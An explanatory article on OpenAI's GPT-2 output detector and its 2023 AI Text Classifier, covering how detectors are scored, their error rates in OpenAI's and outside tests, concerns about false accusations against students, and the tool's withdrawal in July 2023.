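# OpenAI's AI Text Classifier and its withdrawal in 2023

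## The GPT-2 output detector of 2019 and how detectors are scored

In November 2019 OpenAI released a program ("the 2019 detector") that scored how likely a text was to have come from GPT-2, the company's language model of that year. On 31 January 2023 it opened a successor to the public, the AI Text Classifier ("the 2023 classifier"), a free web tool meant to tell AI-written text from human writing. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in a note at the top of the original announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

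### Scoring a detector

A detector is a program that scores a text for how likely it is that an AI wrote it. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector labels a text as AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) treats this choice as the main decision for anyone using a detector, because it determines which kind of mistake the detector will mostly make.

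Suppose a teacher runs ten essays through a detector, five by an AI and five by students. The AI essays score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The students' essays score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector labels four of the five AI essays as AI-written, a true positive rate of 80%. It also labels one of the five student essays as AI-written, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 0% but also lowers the true positive rate to 60%, and no threshold labels all ten essays correctly because one student essay scores higher than two of the AI essays.

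AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. The ten essays make 25 pairs of one AI essay and one student essay, and the AI essay scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give human writing higher scores than AI writing.

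How far the teacher can trust a single accusation also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all the texts the teacher checks. If the teacher checks 100 essays with the threshold back at 0.50, and an AI wrote 50 of them, the detector flags 40 AI essays and 10 human ones, so four flags in five are right. If an AI wrote only 10, the detector flags 8 AI essays and 18 human ones, so most of the accused students are innocent. OpenAI's tests in 2019 used equal numbers of human and AI texts and reported accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. Guessing scores 50% on such a test.

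### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained only to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Its training data, called WebText, came from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, with some approval from other users. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI withheld that version because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

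In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a "staged release" of GPT-2, planning to publish larger versions over time so that people could study each one before the next came out. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) contains OpenAI's own account of the process. Keeping the model secret was becoming less useful anyway, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

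OpenAI released a dataset of GPT-2's outputs along with the May model. According to OpenAI's description, it held 250,000 human-written WebText documents and two million generated texts, with 250,000 for each combination of four model sizes and two sampling methods. OpenAI wanted outside researchers to study detection, bias and misuse. Two of the four models had not yet been released, so the dataset let people practise detecting the output of models they could not yet run.

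### Sampling

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a separate rule picks one of them. Detection turned out to depend heavily on that rule.

Temperature controls how randomly the program chooses each word. At temperature 1, it draws from the model's unaltered probabilities, so an odd word appears now and then. Lower temperatures favour the likely words, and near zero the text becomes predictable and repetitive. Top-K sampling limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely words, such as 40. Nucleus sampling, also known as Top-P, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, say 90%, so the list is short where the next word is nearly certain and long where many words could follow.

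### Word frequencies

The simplest of OpenAI's detection methods needs no language model at all. It counts the words and word pairs in a text, giving less weight to those that are common everywhere, and feeds the counts to a logistic regression. This is a formula that learns a weight for each word or pair, adds the weights up and turns the sum into a probability. Clark, Radford and Wu, who wrote the notes that OpenAI published with the dataset, reported these accuracies:

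| GPT-2 version | Temperature 1 | Top-K 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Detection is better throughout the right-hand column because cutting off the tail leaves detectable patterns in the text. Top-K text has fewer proper nouns than human writing, because each one is rare, and more pronouns, because they are likely in most contexts. Without the cut, the largest model's word counts were much closer to those of human writing. Accuracy also depended on length and was some 15% lower on texts of 500 characters, roughly one long paragraph.

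### Total probability

The second method uses GPT-2 itself to score a finished text. GPT-2 computes the probability of each word given the words before it, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's score. The method compares this score with a cut-off to classify the text. It requires no further training, so researchers call it "zero-shot" detection.

This method was less accurate than a classifier based on word counts. Solaiman and colleagues reported an accuracy of 83% to 85% on Top-K 40 text, while Clark and colleagues gave 81.8% in their notes. Larger models were not reliably better at detection. The smallest GPT-2 detected Top-K text from the largest about as well as the largest did.

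A more basic problem with this method is that a user would have to know how a text was generated before knowing which side of the cut-off to suspect. Top-K text is more probable than human writing because the program never picks an unlikely word, while temperature-1 text is less probable because the program picks unlikely words too often.

Both methods also weakened when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2, that is, trained the finished model further on a narrower task, in this case writing Amazon reviews. On Top-K text, Clark and colleagues found that the word-frequency method fell from 92.7% to 70.2%, and they attributed about half of the drop to the reviews being short. The probability method fell from 81.8% to 76.2%. In their report, Solaiman and colleagues cite only the second result, rounded to 76%, and conclude that an adversary has room to evade a detector that stays the same.

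### The RoBERTa detector

OpenAI based its November 2019 detector on RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than to generate text as GPT-2 does. OpenAI fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, with about 125 and 355 million parameters, to distinguish the output of the largest GPT-2 model from WebText. The test set held 5,000 WebText passages and 5,000 generated ones, each 510 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Accuracy was about 95%.

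That figure comes from a detector with a well-chosen training set. Solaiman and colleagues trained the larger RoBERTa separately on twelve kinds of text, from four sizes of GPT-2 and three sampling methods, and tested each resulting detector on all twelve. The detector trained on the largest model's Top-K text scored just over 99% on Top-K text from every size of GPT-2. It scored between 63% and 74% on nucleus text, and between 50.0% and 50.5% on temperature-1 text. Half of the test passages were human, so the temperature-1 score is about what it would have scored by calling every passage human. The detector had probably learned to spot the missing tail of unlikely words in Top-K text, and classified text with the tail intact as human.

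Training on nucleus text solved most of this problem. The detector trained on the largest model's nucleus output scored between 94.4% and 97.1% on all twelve kinds of text. It scored slightly lower than the specialist on Top-K text and much higher on the other kinds. But this fix required OpenAI to know which sampling methods to prepare for.

A detector trained on Top-K text from the smallest GPT-2 scored 99.9% on that model but 89.5% on the largest, whereas training on the largest model's text carried over well to the smaller ones. A detector built for a current model may therefore work on earlier, smaller models but be less reliable on later, larger ones. Accuracy passed roughly 90% only when texts reached about 100 tokens, or 70 English words, and training on passages of random length helped most with texts shorter than that.

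RoBERTa's success was also relevant to the debate over releasing large models. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a fake-news generator called GROVER and found that the best detector of its output was GROVER itself. They took this as a reason to publish large models. Solaiman and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-2, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size. If that holds in general, defenders don't need a copy of the generator, though they still need plenty of its output.

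### Why 95% was too low

In its November 2019 post, OpenAI judged the detector's 95% accuracy "not high enough" for standalone detection. Three months earlier, it had written that a deployed system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99% on many kinds of generated text.

The gap between those numbers comes from the base rate. If a platform checks 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by AI, a detector that misclassifies 5% of each kind would catch 95 of the AI posts and flag 495 human ones. A detector that misclassifies 0.1% of each kind would catch practically all of the AI posts and flag about 10 human ones.

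OpenAI advised combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as how long someone took to write a text or how many accounts share an internet address. Even a weak detector can then be of some use. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that GROVER, used as a detector, missed nearly all of the model's output but hardly ever flagged human text. They argued that if the detector flags even one or two percent of an account's posts, an investigator has grounds for suspicion. This reasoning is sound for a network with thousands of posts, provided that the false positive rate is well below one percent, but it doesn't help a teacher with one essay.

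OpenAI also predicted that detection would become harder as models grew. Solaiman and colleagues considered the extreme case, a generator that reproduced the distribution of human writing exactly. Its text would contain nothing to detect unless its makers deliberately added a signal, such as a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector also let anyone rewrite a text until it passed.

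### Use on ChatGPT's text

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the 2019 detector was still on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and people used it on ChatGPT's text, which it had not been trained to detect. *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) tested the detector on 50 abstracts from leading medical journals and 50 that ChatGPT had written for the same titles. The AUC was 0.94. At the best threshold, the detector flagged 86% of ChatGPT's abstracts and 6% of the real ones.

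Those are good numbers for a three-year-old program, but they depend on a threshold of 1.46 on a scale of 0 to 100, which the researchers chose to fit these same 100 abstracts. A quarter of ChatGPT's abstracts scored below about 13, so with a threshold of 50 the detector would have missed at least that quarter.

The 2019 detector did worse in larger tests. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million generated texts, with each detector's threshold set so that it flagged 5% of human texts. The larger version of the 2019 detector caught 96.3% of GPT-2's text, 53.7% of ChatGPT's and 33.8% of GPT-4's. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's 2023 comparison on a difficult set of texts, the old detector had an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

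The decline fits OpenAI's forecast, but model size cannot be the whole cause. In the same benchmark, the detector caught 72.4% of the text from GPT-3 but only 47.6% from Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from another company. The detector's unfamiliarity with a model's text seems to have mattered at least as much as the model's size.

Hugging Face's staff added a warning to the model card (the page describing a model and its proper uses) for the smaller version of OpenAI's detector. They strongly advised against using it as a ChatGPT detector to make "grave allegations of academic misconduct against undergraduates and others", because its results on ChatGPT's text might be inaccurate.

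*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reprints the detector's false positive rates from the RAID benchmark for four thresholds on a scale of 0 to 1. The larger version flagged 6.14% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25, 2.91% at 0.5, 1.46% at 0.75 and 0.25% at 0.95. The smaller version, which carries the warning, flagged 8.71%, 6.59%, 5.18% and 3.38% at the same thresholds. Its results could therefore prompt such an allegation against about one human writer in fifteen at 0.5, and about one in thirty even at 0.95.

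## What OpenAI released in January 2023 and why

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and by the time American schools reopened in January, New York City, Los Angeles and other large districts were blocking it. Seattle's schools blocked it in December and later gave teachers access again. The French university Sciences Po warned that it might ban students who used it secretly. O'Brien and Gecker (2023), in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, an Associated Press report on the classifier's launch, described a "panic" among some educators. They also spoke to Devin Page, a technology specialist in a Maryland school district, who expected districts like his to unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once OpenAI's detector was in place. OpenAI itself, however, called the detector "not fully reliable".

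### OpenAI's case for releasing it

Four people signed the announcement: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the policy researcher Lama Ahmad, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team (the group responsible for making its systems safer). They conceded at the start that nobody can reliably detect all AI-written text, but argued that a good classifier could still help against AI text passed off as human, as in automated misinformation campaigns, academic dishonesty, and chatbots that pose as people.

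OpenAI also wanted feedback on "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful", so it released the classifier even though it missed most AI text. It asked teachers, students and parents to report their experiences through a form, and published a preliminary guide to ChatGPT for educators. The tool's page gave an even more modest aim, quoted by Search Engine Journal in *OpenAI Releases Tool To Detect AI-Written Content*, which was to "foster conversation" about the difference between human and AI writing.

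Staff repeated the warnings in interviews. Leike told the AP that the method "will be wrong sometimes" and that nobody should rely on it alone when making decisions. Ahmad said OpenAI only wanted to give school districts the information to decide whether to allow ChatGPT, and wasn't pushing them either way. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases tool to detect machine-written text* (2023), the company was also looking at other approaches, including watermarks.

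### How OpenAI trained the classifier

OpenAI trained its 2019 detector on the output of a single model, GPT-2. For its successor, the company built a broader training set in three steps.

OpenAI began by collecting texts it believed humans had written. The Decoder listed the sources as Wikipedia, the WebText collection that OpenAI had used in 2019, and human demonstrations from the training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model built to follow instructions. In those demonstrations, people wrote example answers to the kinds of requests customers sent to GPT-3. Leike told Fortune (2022) that there were "a few tens of thousands" of them.

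OpenAI then divided each text into a prompt and a response. A demonstration already consists of a request and an answer, while an encyclopedia article could be split by using its opening lines as the prompt and the rest as the response. Finally, OpenAI gave the prompts to a variety of its own and other organisations' language models and collected their responses, so that each human response had an AI counterpart on the same topic.

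Because the human and AI texts were paired by topic, the classifier had to use differences in the writing. If the human texts had been mostly about chemistry and the AI texts mostly about football, it could have scored well by learning to recognise football. The mix of generators addressed a weakness of the 2019 detector, which did poorly on text from models it had not been trained on.

OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on these pairs. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI launches new tool to detect AI-generated text* quotes the company calling the result a "fine-tuned GPT model". This was a change from 2019, when OpenAI found RoBERTa better at detection than a GPT-2 of the same size.

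The human-written half of the data was narrower than the AI-written half. It consisted of encyclopedia articles, web pages popular on Reddit, and sample answers written by people to customers' requests, none of which closely resembles a school essay. OpenAI acknowledged on the tool's page that its human texts might not represent all kinds of human writing.

OpenAI could not explain the classifier's individual judgments either. "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to," Leike told O'Brien and Gecker. The tool therefore gave teachers a label without a reason, and a student who disputed the label had no specific reason to rebut.

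### The five labels

Anyone with a free OpenAI account could paste in a text of at least 1,000 characters, roughly 150 to 250 English words. The classifier gave the text a score between 0 and 1, but the web page showed only one of five labels. OpenAI also kept the model's weights (its trained parameters) private, whereas it had published the 2019 detector in full. The company recognised that people could still learn to evade the classifier by altering a text and resubmitting it until the label changed.

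OpenAI hid the classifier's score from users, which avoided one kind of misunderstanding. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an instructor whose detector reports "98% AI-generated." That number could mean the probability that an AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. In the 2023 classifier, 0.98 was the threshold for the strongest label, and OpenAI had set it high to limit false positives.

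The Decoder recorded the score range for each label and the approximate shares of AI and human texts that received it in OpenAI's "challenge set", a collection of English test texts. The last column below divides the AI share by the human share. A value above 1 means the label was more common on AI texts, and a value near 1 means it did little to distinguish them from human texts.

| Label: AI authorship is ... | Score | Human texts | AI texts | AI share ÷ human share |
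|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 0.7 |
| Possible | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% | 1.3 |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 2.9 |

The bottom row shows the two numbers that OpenAI put in its announcement, a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. The classifier passed just 12% of AI texts as human, labelling them "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to be AI-generated. It labelled the other AI texts that did not count as true positives "unclear" (34% of all AI texts) or "possibly" AI-generated (28%).

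The classifier was hardly better at clearing people. It gave only 20% of human texts one of the two reassuring labels and called half of them "unclear". For a student, an "unlikely" label was almost no better evidence of innocence than "unclear", since the two labels have practically the same ratio.

If OpenAI had lowered the threshold and counted "possibly" as a positive result too, the true positive rate would have risen to 54% and the false positive rate to 30%.

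OpenAI may have removed these percentages from its site by 27 February, according to an update of that date to Topcontent's *The poor success rate of OpenAI's classifier* (2023), a blog post from a marketing firm that recommended rival detectors.

### The two test sets

OpenAI also tested the classifier on a "validation set", where it did far better. The Decoder reported these AUC values for the new classifier and its predecessor:

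| Detector | Validation set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 classifier | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 2019 detector | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The five labels preserve nearly all of the classifier's ability to distinguish AI-written from human-written texts in the challenge set. Ranking those texts by label alone, with ties counted as half, gives an AUC of about 0.64.

Developers normally make a validation set by holding back part of the data they collected for training, so its texts are new to the model but come from familiar sources. A challenge set usually contains harder or less familiar texts. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that the texts in this one were in English, and the news reports that drew on the tool's own page don't describe it. Without knowing which models and which human writers it included, an outsider can't say how much of the fall from 0.97 to 0.66 came from each.

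There are hints that both the AI-generated and the human texts made the challenge set harder. According to The Decoder, the classifier performed worse on text from larger models, so a set with more of that text would be harder to classify. OpenAI had chosen the 0.98 threshold to keep false positives rare, but 9% of the human texts in the challenge set still scored above it.

The 2019 detector's score of 0.95 on the validation set is surprising at first, because the only AI text it had trained on was GPT-2's output. The high score may be partly because both detectors trained on human writing from WebText, so some of the human texts in the set would have resembled the older detector's training data. Whatever the cause, a test on which a three-year-old detector scores 0.95 is too easy to show much progress. OpenAI's claim that the new classifier was "significantly more reliable on text from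 more recent AI systems" rests on the challenge set, where it outscored the 2019 detector by 0.23, compared with 0.02 on the validation set.

The old detector's score of 0.43 is worse than guessing, apparently because the newer AI texts had fewer of the patterns typical of GPT-2 than the human texts did. The result would be the same if OpenAI had deliberately filled the set with texts that detectors misclassify.

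### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through the classifier, 100 of them written by AI, and the error rates from the challenge set apply. The tool would label 26 of the AI essays "likely AI-generated", along with 81 (9%) of the 900 human essays. About 76% of the 107 flagged essays would therefore be students' own work.

If an AI wrote 500 of the essays, the tool flags 130 of them and 45 of the human-written ones, so 74% of its flags are correct.

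When 100 essays in 1,000 are by an AI, the odds that a given essay is one of them are 1 to 9. A "likely" label is 2.9 times as common on AI texts as on human ones (26% divided by 9%), so it multiplies the odds by 2.9, whatever they were before. Here it raises them to about 1 to 3. A detector that flagged 99.9% of AI texts and 0.1% of human ones, the lower end of what OpenAI had thought necessary in 2019, would multiply the odds by about 1,000.

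A flag is therefore more likely to be right than wrong only if AI wrote more than about 26% of the essays being checked. For a flag to be right 95% of the time, that share would have to be about 87%, and a teacher would then have little need for a detector.

A label of "unlikely" or "very unlikely" changed the odds of AI authorship even less. If 100 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the classifier would give one of these labels to 12 AI essays and 180 human ones. About 6% of that group would be AI-written, compared with 10% of all the essays.

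OpenAI recommended the tool as a complement to other methods and not as "a primary decision-making tool". The tool's accuracy supports the warning more than the recommendation. A teacher who already has other grounds for suspicion, and puts the chance that a student used AI at 50%, can raise that estimate to 74% after a "likely" label. An accusation would still have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

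A weak detector is more useful against misinformation campaigns because, as the Middlebury researchers argued, flags add up across many texts from one source. Among 100 long articles on a website, the classifier would flag about 9 if humans had written them all and about 26 if an AI had. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the site's human writers could also cause it if they share a style that the classifier mistakes for AI. However, the 1,000-character minimum ruled out most social media posts.

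### The stated limitations

OpenAI listed six limitations in its announcement. Two of them arise because some texts contain too little evidence of who wrote them. The company called the classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, where there are few word choices to judge, and warned that it sometimes mislabelled longer texts too. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), an outside evaluation, also found the tool very sensitive to length. Very predictable text is hard to classify at any length. OpenAI gave the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whether a person or an AI writes it.

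OpenAI recommended the classifier only for English text because it did significantly worse in other languages. It was also unreliable on computer code. Search Engine Journal attributed the language problem to the training data, which was mostly English text written by adults. It reported that the tool could also make mistakes on children's writing, which mattered because OpenAI was promoting it to schools.

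OpenAI also warned that the classifier would sometimes label human writing as AI-written with high confidence. Part of the reason is the sixth limitation on its list, that neural networks are often poorly calibrated on material unlike their training data, so their scores stop matching how often they are right. If the classifier's scores had been true probabilities, fewer than 2% of the texts scoring above 0.98 would have been human. In an evenly mixed sample with the challenge set's error rates, about 26% would be human. Raising the threshold gives limited protection against these errors because the wrong scores are already near the top of the scale.

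The remaining limitation was that anyone could edit an AI text until the label changed. Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal tried this at the launch with a ChatGPT essay on search engine optimisation. The classifier labelled the original "possibly" AI-generated, then "unclear" after he made minor edits suggested by the writing assistant Grammarly. This was only one essay, but the edits took no special skill. OpenAI said that it could retrain a classifier on successful attacks, but that it was unclear whether detection had the advantage in the long run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested that detectors might have a half-life of only a few months.

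The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on student essays, automated disinformation campaigns, chat transcripts, or text that a person and an AI had written together. The first three correspond to the three uses that OpenAI had given as its reasons for building a classifier. Jointly written text was probably very common among students who used ChatGPT for help.

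## The case against the tool and its withdrawal in July 2023

Critics of the 2023 classifier argued that teachers would act on its labels whatever OpenAI advised, and that a wrong label could seriously harm an honest student. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) made this case in the most detail in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. They tested fourteen detectors, including OpenAI's, and objected that none of them gives a student evidence to contest. Plagiarism software also makes mistakes, but it shows the teacher which source a passage matches.

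The researchers also reported, from their own experience and conversations, that many academics believed detectors' results. They expected a typical teacher to accuse a student over a partly positive result, such as the label "possibly AI-generated" from OpenAI's tool. If they were right, the relevant false positive rate on OpenAI's challenge set is 30% rather than the announced 9%.

The Decoder warned of hasty accusations and said that detectors suggested more control over AI text than anyone had. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Ars Technica in July 2023 that people should not use detectors because of their high false positive rates, a comment Belshaw quotes in *AI writing detectors don't work*.

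At launch, OpenAI had warned against the misuse that critics feared, saying that nobody should use the classifier as the main basis for a decision. When Gizmodo sent questions about the tool, the company referred it back to the launch post. Neither side had much data on whether teachers would heed the warning. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) reported that universities had mostly ignored academics' warnings about detectors. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software to universities, said that 98% of its customers had adopted its AI detector and had checked 65 million essays with it in three months. Those figures show how much universities wanted a detector, but not how often teachers accused someone based only on a detector's label.

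Weber-Wulff and colleagues counted missed AI texts as a harm too, since honest students then compete with cheats for the same credit.

### Tests by outsiders

Journalists were the first to test the classifier. For Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New AI-Detector Isn’t Great at Detecting AI*, a reporter pasted in two articles written by ChatGPT, a fake news story and a piece about ChatGPT itself. The classifier labelled both "possibly" AI-generated. It labelled an excerpt from an article that CNET had produced with an AI's help "unlikely" to be AI-generated, and about ten of Gizmodo's own recent articles "very unlikely".

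Zeyan Liu and three colleagues at the University of Kansas ran a much larger test for *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*. They collected abstracts of research papers in three disciplines and had ChatGPT write whole abstracts from the papers' titles, complete abstracts from their first halves, and polish finished ones. For each task in each discipline, they ran 300 ChatGPT texts and their human originals through the classifier. They counted the labels "possibly" and "likely" as verdicts of AI authorship. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's texts that received either label.

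| ChatGPT's task | Computer science | Physics | Humanities and social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole abstract | 80.7% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Write the second half | 63.7% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Polish a human abstract | 6.3% | 4.3% | 6.0% |

Length probably explains part of the drop in the middle row, because the researchers submitted only the second halves and the tool did badly on short texts. For the bottom row, a person supplied all the content and ChatGPT rewrote the sentences. The classifier rated more than half of these abstracts "unclear", so it would have been unlikely to flag an essay that a student had drafted and asked ChatGPT to improve. Schools differ on whether using ChatGPT this way is cheating.

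In the first task, the classifier correctly identified 51% of the human abstracts in computer science, 70% in physics, and 84% in the humanities and social sciences. Most of the errors were "unclear" ratings, which the researchers counted as errors for human and AI texts alike. The classifier rated 45.3% of the human computer-science abstracts "unclear", 3.7% "possibly" AI-generated and none "likely". Across the three disciplines, it rated 23 of the 900 human abstracts "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated, and only two of those were "likely".

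Weber-Wulff and colleagues used only 54 texts, but theirs were more varied. People wrote eighteen of them, nine in English and nine in other languages that a translation program then put into English. ChatGPT wrote the other 36, of which eighteen were left unaltered, nine were edited by a person, and nine were rewritten by the paraphrasing program Quillbot. The researchers wrote the human texts for the test and kept them off the internet, so no detector could have been trained on them.

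The classifier flagged none of the 18 human texts, even as "possibly" AI-generated. It missed 16 of the 36 AI texts, including seven of the nine that Quillbot had rewritten. On the strictest scoring, which counted only "likely" as correct for AI texts and "very unlikely" for human ones, it classified 29 of 54 texts correctly (54%) and tied for eighth among the fourteen tools.

The 2019 detector came third in the same test, with 39 of 54 texts right (72%), though it flagged two of the translated human texts. OpenAI had promoted the new classifier as far more reliable on recent AI text, yet it scored lower than the 2019 detector. Strict scoring penalised the new classifier's cautious labels, but it still trailed when the researchers gave partial credit. The old detector did poorly in the Kansas researchers' test on abstracts by ChatGPT, where its smaller version had an F1 score (a combined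 measure of catching AI texts and avoiding false flags, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.07 to 0.11. Given these conflicting results, a test of 54 texts is too small to settle which of OpenAI's detectors was better.

The classifier was also inconsistent. Weber-Wulff and colleagues made two sets of nine ChatGPT texts by the same method, and the classifier labelled seven texts "likely" in one set but only two in the other. Suspecting a mistake of their own, they uploaded some documents again and got different results, so the verdict in a misconduct case could depend on when a teacher ran the check.

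The table below compares outside results on unaltered ChatGPT text with those from OpenAI's challenge set. The Kansas row combines the three disciplines.

| Test | AI texts: "likely" | AI texts: "likely" or "possibly" | Human texts: "likely" | Human texts: "likely" or "possibly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's challenge set | 26% | 54% | 9% | 30% |
| *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* | 21% | 71% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
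| Weber-Wulff and colleagues | 50% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

The results differ most on human texts. Eighteen texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 9%, since a detector with that rate would flag none of them about one time in five. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result on the 900 abstracts. The classifier also gave its "very unlikely" label to a smaller share of human texts in the challenge set (5%) than in the other tests: 29% of the human abstracts, 17 of the 18 human texts in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' test, and all of the Gizmodo articles. OpenAI's challenge set must have contained human writing that was unusually difficult to classify.

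So the classifier probably mistook fluent prose by educated adults for AI writing much less often than OpenAI's 9% figure suggested. These three tests don't refute the critics, though, because scientists, academics and journalists wrote the human texts. OpenAI itself expected more errors on writing unlike the classifier's training data, so a teacher of twelve-year-olds couldn't rely much on results from physics abstracts.

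The classifier was also easy to evade. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, compared ChatGPT's answers to course questions with students' answers. The review *AI for scientific integrity* reports that OpenAI's classifier mistook 49% of the study's AI answers for human writing on average, compared with 32% for GPTZero, a rival detector. After a paraphrasing program rewrote the answers, these figures rose to 98% and 95%.

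### The study of non-native English writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

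The researchers attributed this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a limited vocabulary. To test the explanation, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. Learners of English could therefore reduce their risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

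One of the seven detectors in the study, listed as "OpenAI", was the 2019 detector, not the 2023 classifier. The web address in the methods section is that of the 2019 detector's page on Hugging Face. The researchers used this detector on 15 March 2023, when the newer tool was already available.

The 61% figure therefore does not measure bias in the 2023 classifier, which may or may not have had the same problem. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on examples instead of applying a perplexity cut-off, but a trained detector can still learn to associate plain wording with AI. In the closest thing to a direct test, Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran nine translated texts through the classifier, and it flagged none of them. This is weak evidence, because machine-translated English differs from the English that learners write. Liang and colleagues advised against using any detector to assess students, particularly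 non-native speakers.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after its release, and announced this only in the two-sentence note at the top of the January post. The tool's old address showed a "Page Not Found" message, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*.

The press took some days to report the withdrawal. *AI Correction* (2023), an article on the news site Voicebot.ai, appeared on 24 July, and Times Higher Education followed on 26 July. It is unclear who noticed the withdrawal first.

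In that note, OpenAI said it was working to incorporate feedback and was researching "more effective provenance techniques" for text, meaning ways to trace where a text came from. It gave no date and did not commit to releasing anything. For audio and visual content, however, it said it had "made a commitment to develop and deploy" ways for users to tell whether an AI had generated it.

The commitment on audio and visual content was part of a wider agreement. On 21 July, the day after the date in the note, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the full text, whose fifth item shares sixteen consecutive words with the note, from "develop and deploy" to "AI-generated".

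Under that item, the companies agreed to build watermarks or provenance systems for audio and visual content, and to offer tools for checking whether a piece came from their own systems. The promise applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and only to systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the commitments as only a first step towards binding rules.

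Some coverage did not make clear that the watermarking would exclude text. *AI*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, listed text among the content that the companies would watermark, but the White House official it quoted mentioned only audio and visual content.

### What OpenAI left unexplained

The only reason OpenAI gave for withdrawing the tool was its low accuracy. That doesn't explain the timing, because the weakness, as The Decoder remarked, "was known all along". OpenAI had published the tool's error rates at launch.

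The note contained no new error rates, so outsiders could not tell whether the classifier had got worse since January or whether OpenAI had changed its mind about what was acceptable. OpenAI did not describe the feedback it had received from teachers and students, although it had said that collecting this feedback was one purpose of the release. The note also included no advice for teachers who had already acted on a label.

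Commentators guessed at OpenAI's reasons. Voicebot.ai inferred that the tool was not working well enough, or not improving fast enough, for OpenAI to keep supporting it, which fits the little that OpenAI said. GPT-4 had come out in March, after the classifier's release, and OpenAI already knew that the classifier did worse on text from larger models. Its accuracy may well have fallen on text from the newest models, but OpenAI published no figures to confirm this.

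The Decoder wondered whether OpenAI had released the tool as "anti-marketing", to show that AI detectors, including its own, don't work. It offered no evidence, and OpenAI's openness about the error rates fits equally well with its stated wish for feedback.

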